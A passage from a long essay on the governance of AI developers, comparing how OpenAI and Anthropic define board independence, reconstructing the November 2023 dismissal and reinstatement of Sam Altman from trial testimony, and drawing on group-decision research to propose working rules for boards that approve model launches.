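| Paragraph 15 of the California memorandum | OpenAI Group's own board | A job at the company, or any relationship or interest that could compromise judgment |
| Nasdaq's listing rules | The company's board, within fixed limits | Recent employment, more than $120,000 a year in pay besides board fees, certain family ties, or running a firm that has large dealings with the company |
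| Delaware case law | A judge, for one decision at a time | A personal interest in that decision, or a strong tie to someone who has one |

Paragraph 15 of the memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. The wording is broad, since almost any tie "could" compromise a director's judgment, but the board decides whether its own members qualify. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent and the standard it uses. The board has so much discretion that the rule means little without this information.

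Nasdaq's limits are clearer but generous, and would apply to OpenAI only if it listed there. A director who runs another firm does not count as independent if either business pays the other more than 5% of the recipient's annual revenue or $200,000, whichever is greater. OpenAI's projections imply revenue of around $35 billion in 2026, so Vince's bank could pay it $1.75 billion that year without exceeding the limit. The rule also covers only payments, so a start-up that could not survive without OpenAI's models would be far below the limit, even though its chief executive would have strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Owning shares in a supplier does not automatically disqualify a director either.

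Judges can consider friendships, careers and donations for college buildings, which makes their test the most realistic, but they usually apply it after the decision, when someone has sued. Since the 2025 amendments, directors of a listed company who pass the exchange's test have a strong presumption in their favour in Delaware courts. Under the same amendments, a director isn't suspect merely because an interested person nominated them. That is fair to many directors, but it makes a director's tie to a powerful chief executive harder to challenge.

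### Anthropic's trustees and directors

Anthropic keeps its overseers more separate from its board. In its prospectus, it describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". None of them sits on the company's board, so none has to both serve stockholders and check on the company. "Financially disinterested" covers only money, though, so a trustee who owns no shares could still be an old friend of the founders or agree with them about nearly everything.

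The trust is also meant to influence directors through their gratitude for being selected. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* observed in 2023 that directors selected by the trust will owe duties to shareholders but "won't easily forget those who nominated them". Anthropic intends the trust to select four of its seven directors, and the trustees have nothing to gain from a higher share price.

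The other three have a great deal to gain. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei hold about 245 million and 241 million Class A shares respectively, including some options, according to Financial Express. Each holding was worth about $27 billion at the opening price in November 2026. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 5%, each would lose more than $1.3 billion on paper, before counting their charitable pledges. Yasmin Razavi comes from Spark Capital, an investment firm, according to *Anthropic*, an organisation chart of the company (Palazzolo, 2026). None of the three would have to leave the room, since owning the company's shares isn't a legal conflict in itself.

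Daniela Amodei, the president, also chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors. The usual reasoning is that a controlling owner can protect its own interests. The Standard reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. This means that a trust that exists partly to check the executives also legally allows one of them to help nominate directors.

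The president's seat on the committee probably changes little for now, because the trust and the founders decide every board seat between them, whatever the committee recommends. But the committee also hears about new trustees in advance, so she can learn early who will be supervising her company. Anthropic could easily give up the exemption, and Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, would be an obvious replacement for her on the committee.

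OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in paragraph 16 of the memorandum, which allows only independent directors on the OpenAI Group board committees that handle audit and risk, pay, and nominations. Altman therefore can't join the nominating committee. He can still vote on its candidates because he sits on the Foundation's board, which appoints the company's directors.

Anthropic's business partners put pressure on it mainly through contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash for chip rent. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% on notes issued during a period of breach. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Nobody on Palazzolo's list of directors works for either company, so recusal would not relieve this pressure. A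 missed revenue target would worry all directors equally, including those the trust elected.

Rijo also found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. This voting power hardly matters while the founders control the general vote, but it could matter once their special share is gone, if the proxies are still in force.

### Should the boards share directors?

OpenAI can make a reasonable case for overlap. Parent companies often put their own people on a subsidiary's board, because directors who attend both sets of meetings know what the business is doing and can act on it quickly. A separate Foundation board would depend more on managers' summaries, and the history of the Hugging Face attack shows how much those can omit. Directors who serve on both boards can also apply the mission to the company's ordinary decisions about budgets and products. Two boards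 with different members might argue for months while a competitor released its next model.

Sharing knowledge is a weaker reason for overlapping boards than it seems, because observers can also share it. Kolter and Christiano can already attend the company's board meetings without being its directors, and the Foundation could appoint several more observers on the same terms. Separate boards also would not leave OpenAI in a lasting deadlock, because the Foundation can replace the company's directors.

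Separating the boards also has drawbacks. Anthropic's trustees have no divided duties, but they don't attend the meetings where directors discuss a launch, so they may find out too late that they should have objected. Good candidates are also scarce, and a charity that pays modestly would be competing for them with companies that offer shares.

On balance, the Foundation should have a majority of directors who serve only on its board. That means six of 11, so four of the nine dual directors would have to leave the company's board. If OpenAI instead kept all nine in both roles, it would need to add eight Foundation-only directors, making a board of 19. With six separate directors, the Foundation could hold a valid meeting about the company's IPO without the directors who serve on both boards. Five shared directors would be enough to keep the two boards informed. The six would also need their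 own lawyer, since OpenAI Group's lawyers represent the company.

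## Removing a chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four lost their seats on the board. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole business at the time, so the directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him without permission from investors or anyone else.

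The public knows much more about these events than it did in 2023, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put most of the participants under oath. Nearly all of them have their own conduct or interests to defend. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley voted to dismiss Altman, who was a defendant in the lawsuit. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, now runs another AI company. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist, also voted to dismiss Altman. He testified in October 2025 that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his lawyers (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

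### Three empty seats

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, an investor, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Musk's companies, left by the spring. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the summer to run for president. The remaining directors did not replace them. Press accounts describe a stalemate in which the outside directors wanted an expert on AI safety and suspected that anyone Altman proposed would be loyal to him.

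The departures left three employees (Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman) and three outsiders (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) on the board. Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which was the case after the departures. The four directors who dismissed Altman were a majority of the six, but on the earlier board of nine they would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd.

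The vacancies made the dismissal possible but also easier to reverse, because a major decision rested with only four people, one of whom reported to Altman. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

### The complaints about candour

Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. The directors did not accuse him of a single major lie, but McCauley said, according to Courthouse News, that smaller interactions had given her "real doubt" about trusting him.

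Toner learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, according to Robertson and Lopatto's trial notes (2026). Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT launched, also testified about the board's concern over the release, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to matter much, which counts in Altman's favour. But the board of a nonprofit with a safety mission could reasonably expect to be told about a new public product.

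More seriously, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

| Complaint against Altman | Source | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toner had to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | Toner | Sworn and first-hand, but doesn't show that anyone meant to hide it |
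| He falsely told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review | Murati; Sutskever relied on her | Sworn and first-hand from Murati; Altman denies being dishonest |
| He gave Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, conflicting accounts of how the company would be run | Sutskever | Sworn and first-hand, though the two may have understood him differently |
| He told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved one | Insiders, through the reporter Keach Hagey | Alleged |
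| Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Sutskever, who heard it from Murati, who cited another executive | Disputed; Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has denied that it fired him |

At the trial, Altman rejected this account and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report that when Musk's lawyer pressed him on the directors' accusations, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it.

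A pattern of small incidents can be a good reason to dismiss a chief executive, because directors can't do their job if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. But such a pattern is hard to prove, and harder to explain to employees who have had only good experiences with the person.

### A 52-page memo

The outside directors got most of their written evidence from Sutskever. He first raised his concerns with Toner, whom he had not often dealt with before. Later, either D'Angelo or all three outside directors asked him for screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to the three outside directors as a disappearing email, and wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He did not tell Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions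 disappear. He told the directors he thought they should dismiss Altman.

Sutskever believed that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. On many points, the directors had one witness and a colleague who believed her, though they may have thought that two senior executives had independently reached the same view. The Verge (2026) reported Toner's testimony that both executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

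Sutskever hadn't checked the claims. He never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion about the safety review Altman had allegedly misreported, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through that review. He hadn't asked Brad Lightcap, another executive, about the Y Combinator story, or Brockman about a claim that an earlier employer had fired him. The memo suggested people for the board to talk to, but Sutskever could not recall discussing this with the other directors. Asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named, he said it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

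The memo may still be accurate. Murati, who had seen Altman's conduct herself, has since repeated her central complaints under oath. But the directors didn't have that testimony in November 2023, and they dismissed Altman without knowing which of the memo's claims a few phone calls would have confirmed.

### The vote and the five days that followed

The four directors signed the document on Thursday 16 November. The next day, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, where he was getting ready to watch a Formula 1 race, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (China Entrepreneur magazine, 2026) takes this account from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who conducted more than 300 interviews.

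The board's public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work (Fortune, 2023). The board named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman and Pachocki resigned from the company that day. Sutskever had accused Altman of setting Pachocki against him, so Pachocki's resignation suggests that he saw the matter very differently from Sutskever.

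In texts published in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, Altman claimed that the directors had asked him on Saturday morning to come back. On Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had contacted the other first. Anthropic saw practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

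The executives warned the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She was legally right, since the directors' duty was to the charitable mission, but it was a very bad thing to say to people whose cooperation she needed. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was one of them.

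On Sunday evening, during talks with the board, Murati texted Altman that the directors had explained their reasons to her and wanted a new chief executive other than her that night. They chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who left with him.

On Monday OpenAI's employees threatened in a letter to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless he returned. More than 700 of about 770 signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who now regretted his vote, also signed. The board had four members after removing Altman and Brockman, so the three outside directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, could still have outvoted Sutskever. But they agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman. D'Angelo stayed on a new three-person board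 with Bret Taylor, who became its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

### Why legal authority did not hold

Employees had almost no evidence to weigh against their own experience of Altman. The board's statement gave no example of what he had hidden, and the directors did not add one in the following days. Murati pressed the directors for their reasons and had heard them at length by Sunday, but the staff had not. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", so he seems not to have thought they needed persuading.

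The directors also lacked a successor who wanted the result they wanted. They had appointed Murati because she knew the company and shared some of their doubts about Altman, but she spent the weekend trying to get him back. Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reports that at the trial she still called him "not always" candid, but blamed the directors for "complete and utter chaos" and said that OpenAI had been at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Someone can think a colleague manages badly and still think that removing him overnight would be worse, but the directors had apparently not asked Murati whether she thought so. Toner said in a deposition that Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out without realising that she would determine the outcome.

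Microsoft then took away the directors' main advantage, which was that employees who quit usually lose their tools, their unfinished work and some of their income. OpenAI's staff could expect to lose much less, because Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology. Late on Sunday, Altman wrote to Murati that if they failed to win back the company, they would still "have a new thing and the compute and the ip". If the staff had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with hardly any researchers.

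Employees also had a financial reason to act fast. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Someone with shares worth $2 million at that price could expect to sell some of them soon if Altman returned, but might be left with nothing if the company collapsed. Even if the sale was no one's main motive, it gave employees a personal interest in Altman's return, in addition to loyalty to him and fear for the company.

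The number of signatures probably overstates how much the staff admired Altman. Once most colleagues had signed, refusing would have been awkward, especially if he came back. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety policy at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The letter was also not entirely spontaneous, since Altman asked Murati on Sunday evening whether the team should send the board a letter, and later that night suggested a petition in which everyone would threaten to quit. The texts don't show who had the idea first. But even reluctant signatures mattered, because the directors could not run the company if most of those people left.

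Rivals added to the pressure. Murati feared that researchers would go to Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI, and keeping them together around Microsoft and Salesforce became a key part of her plan, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*. The directors had no comparable plan. Unlike Altman, they could not wait, because each day of uncertainty made resignations more likely.

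### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale to investigate, according to OpenAI's *Sam Altman returns as CEO* (2023). The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings but not the full report.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the former board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems among managers and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters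 that the former directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

According to the summary, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding does little to exonerate him, though people often treat it as an exoneration. A board may dismiss a chief executive simply because it has lost confidence in him, and very few cases leave it no choice. The published summary contains no judgment on the useful question of whether a sensible board should have dismissed Altman on this evidence.

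WilmerHale also found that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. This is evidence against a popular story from 2023 that the directors had seen a frightening new model and tried to stop it. The finding is harder to reconcile with Murati's testimony about the safety board. It can still be correct, because her complaint was about Altman's truthfulness rather than a dangerous model, but false reports about safety checks would themselves be a safety problem.

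Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so finding that he should leave would have reopened the crisis they had been appointed to end. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he felt too removed from the review to vouch for its integrity. The board unanimously endorsed Altman's rehiring, as the committee had recommended. It also made him a director again, added a whistleblower hotline and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Toner and McCauley responded that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. OpenAI could have helped readers choose between these positions by publishing the full findings, with witnesses' names removed where necessary.

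### Three readings

Many of the dismissal's defenders think the directors made the right decision but carried it out badly. All three outside directors concluded that they could not trust Altman, as did a co-founder who had worked with him for eight years. Murati and Sutskever have stood by their main complaints under oath, although neither had much to gain by 2026 from reviving the quarrel. Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* reported Murati's testimony that after his return Altman kept telling different people what he thought they wanted to hear, and this adds a little support for the defenders' view. But the decision is hard to separate from its execution, because deciding well included checking the evidence, and the directors had not done that.

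Others think there was no good reason to dismiss Altman. The memo was largely second-hand, its worst allegations were unchecked, and he never got a chance to reply. Murati described her own complaints as "very much around management", and managers who frustrate their colleagues usually get a warning first. OpenAI's lawyers also hinted that Toner had divided loyalties. They asked Sutskever about an article she had published in October 2023, which he remembered as praising Anthropic, and about her former links to a charity whose co-head had married Anthropic's president. Sutskever thought publishing the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and he had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. Toner has accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her out over it. The merger talks add to the suspicion of divided loyalties, although they began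 after the vote and the lawyers' questions produced no evidence that anyone had planned them beforehand. Those who think the dismissal was unjustified also have to explain why Murati, who wanted Altman back, agrees that he wasn't always honest.

A third interpretation is that no board could have made such a decision last. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described the nonprofit's safeguards as unable to withstand "raw money power". The facts about Microsoft, the share sale and the letter support this. OpenAI had a nonprofit's legal duties but relied on investors for its computing and on shares to keep its staff, and four different directors would have faced the same pressures. Murati said in 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted, though she is judging her own role.

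The events don't show that a well-prepared board would also have failed, because this board was not well prepared. The staff were reacting to its silence as well as to money. The directors could, in principle, have accepted a much smaller OpenAI. Campbell testified that commercial products needed large amounts of computing power but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A nonprofit that agreed could have survived Microsoft's offer to hire its staff, though it would have had little influence over what its former employees built next.

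The evidence suggests that the directors had serious grounds for an urgent investigation, and perhaps for a dismissal, but had not established enough to dismiss Altman that week. A dismissal without clear reasons was very likely to fail because staff and investors stood to lose so much. Even with clear reasons, it might have failed, because the board would still have had to win over Murati and Microsoft.

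### What the directors could have done differently

By the summer of 2023 the board had three vacancies, and the directors disagreed about candidates. They could have agreed that Altman and the outside directors would each choose one person and that everyone would have to accept the third. This might have given Altman enough support to survive a vote. But a board with an experienced new director would have investigated better, and employees would have found its verdict harder to ignore.

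When the memo arrived, the directors knew that most of it depended on Murati and that it named other witnesses. An outside lawyer could have compared her screenshots with the safety board's records and asked Kwon a few questions. Keeping such an inquiry secret would have been difficult. If each of six interviews carried a 10% chance that Altman would hear about it, there would have been a 47% chance of his finding out before they ended. The directors could have limited this risk by starting with the written records and one or two witnesses.

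On 16 November, the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman could have used the same votes to put him on leave for a month while a law firm investigated. They would have promised to hear his answer. Employees would have had a date to wait for, and Nadella would have had less reason to offer everyone a job. Altman could have used the month to campaign for his return, and he would have had many allies. A month might have been too short, since WilmerHale's investigation took three. Even so, leave would have been easier to defend than dismissal, and easier to reverse if the evidence turned out to be weak.

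If the directors were determined to dismiss Altman at once, they needed to know beforehand whether Murati would stay and whether she would tell the staff that she agreed. They knew she had criticised Altman in private, but that didn't mean she would agree to replace him. If she said no, they should have had Shear or someone else ready before the vote. They also knew how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft. If they had told Nadella days in advance, he might have warned Altman, but they could have called Nadella between the vote and the announcement to explain their reasons and promise that the partnership would continue.

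The public statement should have included examples. The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati, since describing the safety-board incident would have identified her as the source. Toner's account of learning about ChatGPT from Twitter would not have exposed anyone else, because it was her own experience. A lawyer could have cleared two or three incidents of that kind for publication. The directors could also have told employees, without giving anything up, that they supported the share sale.

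Over the weekend the directors seem to have asked Altman back, then refused him, then hired Shear, all while talking to Anthropic. On Sunday Altman texted Murati that his team suspected the board wanted OpenAI's technology to go to Anthropic. With opinion hardening against them, the directors would have done better to announce an independent investigation on Saturday and promise to accept its result. Altman's supporters could have accepted that as an alternative to his immediate return.

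By Tuesday the directors had little bargaining power left, but Altman still needed their agreement to return without a long legal fight. They obtained a review and kept him and Brockman off the new board at first. They could also have asked for a written promise to publish the review's findings in full. They knew the new directors would work with Altman every week and would be uncomfortable publishing criticism of him unless they had to.

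## How well-meaning boards misjudge, and working rules that help

Many of the mistakes OpenAI's directors made in November 2023 are common on boards with much less at stake. Holden Karnofsky had already described several of them in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*. When he wrote it, he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and sat on its board and four others. He had earlier been a director of OpenAI, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He was writing about boards in general, from experience rather than data, so his claims need comparing with research on groups and boards.

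### Power without a clear job

Karnofsky thinks work goes well when one person has the power to do it, enough time, agreed responsibility for it, and something to lose if it goes badly. A chief executive usually has all four, but a nonprofit director often has only the power. Directors rarely settle which of them is watching the accounts and which is watching the chief executive, so at a critical moment each may assume another is dealing with the problem. Usually only the other directors can remove a director.

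Karnofsky finds that such boards tend either to interfere in everything or to approve whatever the chief executive proposes. He thinks they should focus on judging the chief executive, choosing and reviewing directors, protecting the board's own powers and watching for irreversible risks, and mostly stay out of the way on other matters. In his view, a good director would get the chief executive replaced if the mission required it, but not otherwise.

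Reid Hoffman, who once sat on OpenAI's board, uses a traffic light to describe a board's stance toward its chief executive. On green, the chief executive decides and the directors advise. On yellow, the directors have doubts, and they should agree how long the yellow stage will last and what would end it. On red, they have decided to replace the chief executive. OpenAI's directors largely skipped the yellow stage in 2023.

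### Too little time

The directors Karnofsky has in mind may spend only a few hours a year on the job, far less than directors of large companies do. A director who knows little asks basic questions that staff find tiresome, and may learn to stop asking them.

Boards can save some time by using a consent agenda, which groups routine items into a single vote without discussion (a reader mentions this in the LessWrong discussion of *Nonprofit boards are weird*). Karnofsky suggests reserving about an hour of full-board time a year for irreversible risks, and more if a third of the directors are worried about something. An hour a year may be enough for a small charity, but it is far too little for a company whose models can break into other people's networks.

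### Deference to a founder

The psychologist Irving Janis argued in the 1970s that groups make bad decisions when members care more about agreeing than about being right. He called this groupthink and based the theory on disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the case studies and 11 laboratory studies that followed. The best-supported part of the theory concerns leaders who push their own solution.

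In one experiment, groups whose leader was trained to be directive suggested fewer solutions and used less of the available information. In another, groups tended to adopt a solution their leader announced early, but members privately agreed with the group's choice less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. A unanimous board vote can therefore hide a lot of doubt. Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser (2001), in *Testing the groupthink model*, also found more symptoms of groupthink and fewer facts discussed under such leaders. Their paper is probably the published version of a 1994 study that Esser had already counted, so it adds little new evidence.

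None of these experiments tested a real board. A founder who has been right for years and helped recruit the directors probably has more influence than a leader in a laboratory, and may sway them without stating a view. Esser describes a study of the Iran–Contra affair which concluded that officials did what they thought President Reagan wanted.

Deferring to the founder is sometimes sensible, because the founder often knows the most. The same LessWrong reader objects that some organisations are one person's project and would barely survive that person's departure. That risk is a reason to prepare for the departure, especially at a company that claims its mission matters more than any individual.

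### Directors from one circle

The evidence is poor for Janis's view that close-knit groups are the most vulnerable to groupthink. Esser reports an analysis of nine laboratory studies that found no overall link between closeness and the quality of decisions. An article in The Psychologist likewise finds no empirical support for the idea that close-knit groups produce groupthink. When researchers re-examined Janis's historical cases, the better predictors were isolation from outsiders, similar backgrounds and beliefs, and a leader with a favourite answer. So directors can safely be friends, provided they don't all share the same assumptions. One weakness of the historical evidence is that most of these cases were already famous failures, and people who know the outcome can easily find warning signs.

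The usual remedy is to appoint independent directors. *Board of director effectiveness and informal institutions* (Solarino and Boyd, 2022) lists earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) of whether companies with more independent directors perform better. The best known pooled 159 samples covering about 40,000 companies and found a correlation of 0.023, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation listed is 0.08, which would explain less than 1% of the differences in performance. The paper's own analysis covers 86 articles and 40 countries and suggests that independence helps more where social norms support it.

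A mission guardian should care more about misconduct than about profit. Lehigh University's *First Global Meta-Analysis of Board Independence* reports that companies with more independent boards had less fraud, price-fixing and similar wrongdoing. The link was small, though about twice as strong as the one with performance, and it was strongest for independent audit committees. It may exist only because well-run companies choose more independent directors. But the audit committee finding fits Karnofsky's complaint about unclear jobs, since an audit committee knows what it is supposed to check.

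A director can be formally independent and still come from the same circle as the other directors. A commenter on *Open board recruitment should be a norm*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), recommends directors from outside the movement, such as people with long experience of ordinary nonprofits. That would be good advice for an AI developer too, but a board needs a few members who would find each other's assumptions strange, and replacing safety researchers with chief executives wouldn't achieve that, because the new directors would also come from a single circle.

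### Exceptions that become normal

Suppose a developer's rule requires 200 hours of outside testing before a launch. One model is late, so the directors accept 160 hours, and nothing bad happens. For each later launch, managers propose a fifth less testing than last time, and the directors agree. The fifth launch gets only 66 hours, although no director ever voted to cut testing by two-thirds. Five safe launches are weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because even if each launch carried a 5% chance of disaster, all five would pass safely 77% of the time. Directors can protect themselves by comparing each request with the original rule instead of the last exception.

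Boards may also defend an exception because they approved it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played managers who had to invest again after an earlier investment had gone well or badly. The study became the standard demonstration of escalating commitment, in which people put more into a failing project when they were responsible for starting it.

Escalation of commitment has not replicated reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people, who simply put more money into the more promising projects. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's replication database lists that failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. Escalation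 probably happens under some conditions, but a board that funded a model won't necessarily cling to it.

An easy precaution is to have someone who did not argue for the first decision lead the second. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). For example, a director who argued for training a model could still vote on its release, but a colleague would run the review.

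### The belief that staying ahead serves safety

This belief could well be true, but it can excuse almost any release, whether the company is ahead or behind. If directors accept it for every launch, it doesn't help them decide which launches to approve.

When managers argue that a compromise will protect the company's lead, directors can ask how many weeks it would gain and what the company will do with them. Suppose managers want to skip a month of testing to stay three months ahead. If they plan to spend two of those months testing the next model, the compromise might be worth making. If they have given the same reason for four launches and have never used any of the lead for safety work, the directors should stop believing it. Directors should look for evidence that a company will give up some of its position, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

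Janis counted unquestioned belief in the group's own morality among the symptoms of groupthink. One study in Esser's review found more of it in groups whose leaders promoted a favourite solution. A founder with a noble mission and a strong opinion about the next launch creates similar conditions.

### Rules a board can adopt

Good procedure seems to help. In a study of 19 international crises that Esser describes, American presidents tended to get worse results when their advisers made more procedural errors, such as ignoring alternatives. The evidence for particular rules is much more uneven.

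Directors should write their criteria for approving a model before they have to decide on one. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people respond to bad news about a project and found that setting a minimum target in advance was among the three most effective. But a rule written in advance may not fit a danger that appears later, and engineers may learn to satisfy only its wording. Directors should therefore be free to reject a model that meets the criteria, but they should have to explain in writing any decision to approve one that doesn't.

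The evidence for recording reasons is weaker than one might expect. Simonson and Staw also found that people persisted less with losing projects when others judged how they had decided instead of how things turned out. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 replication on this kind of accountability as failed. In other experiments that Esser reviewed, groups that expected to answer for a decision shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks, though a follow-up found similar effects only among men. A plaintiff's lawyers can also obtain written reasons, which tempts directors to write nothing informative. Reasons are still worth recording, because without them the next board can't tell whether a decision was an exception or a rule.

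Karnofsky recommends holding part of every meeting without the chief executive or other employees. The chair should schedule this private session rather than ask whether anyone wants one, because whoever says yes would look like a complainer. The experiments on directive leaders give some indirect support for this practice. The session takes perhaps half an hour, and the chief executive, who could correct the directors' mistakes, is absent. The directors should therefore put any serious accusation to the chief executive before acting on it. At Anthropic, both Amodeis would have to leave the room, and the lead independent director could run the session.

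He also wants a regular review of the chief executive, in which one director interviews the executive's direct reports. He admits that staff hold back even when promised anonymity, but has found these reviews useful anyway. An annual review would have given OpenAI's directors several people's accounts of the chief executive before 2023, and would have taken perhaps a week of one director's time.

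A board needs its own lawyer because a company lawyer works with the chief executive every day and can't comfortably advise directors on overruling that person. At $1,500 an hour, 200 hours a year would cost $300,000, which is trivial for these companies. A larger drawback is that lawyers often advise saying as little as possible, so directors should ask which facts they can safely publish rather than whether to publish any.

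A board can also assign one member to argue against whatever most of the others favour, and rotate the job. Colleagues may discount an objection they know was assigned, so the dissenter needs time and access to the testers to find real weaknesses. Choosing people who don't mind arguing also helps. In a laboratory study that Esser reviewed, groups of highly dominant people disagreed more, took longer, felt less anxious and made better decisions.

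Fixed terms make it easier to part with a director who no longer suits the job. Someone who is excellent at one stage of an organisation's life may not be later, according to board advice on The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of forum posts. But a director who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single six-year term would avoid this, though the board would sometimes lose an expert it would struggle to replace.

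Karnofsky thinks any organisation that faces serious public criticism should have a crisis plan. An AI developer's plan should name two people who have agreed to serve as interim chief executive, list who must be told in the first hour, and include a draft explanation for staff. The plan might leak, and naming successors can start a rivalry. The board can limit both risks by keeping the plan with its lawyer and reviewing the names every year.

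### Size, membership and binding force

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the design choices for a body that a company creates to promote its own ethical behaviour. Most such bodies only advise, but a company designing a committee with real power faces nearly all the same questions.

| Body | Members |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts | 22 |
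| Microsoft's AETHER Committee | 20 |
| Axon's policing ethics board | 11 |
| Google's external advisory council | 8 |

Schuett and colleagues think that larger boards can handle more cases and include more kinds of people, while members of smaller boards can talk more easily. A conflict of interest also matters more on a small board, since one member is a fifth of a committee of five. Karnofsky would limit a board to ten members because he finds it difficult to hold productive meetings with more. Seven seems about right for a board that reviews launches, since two members could step aside and still leave five.

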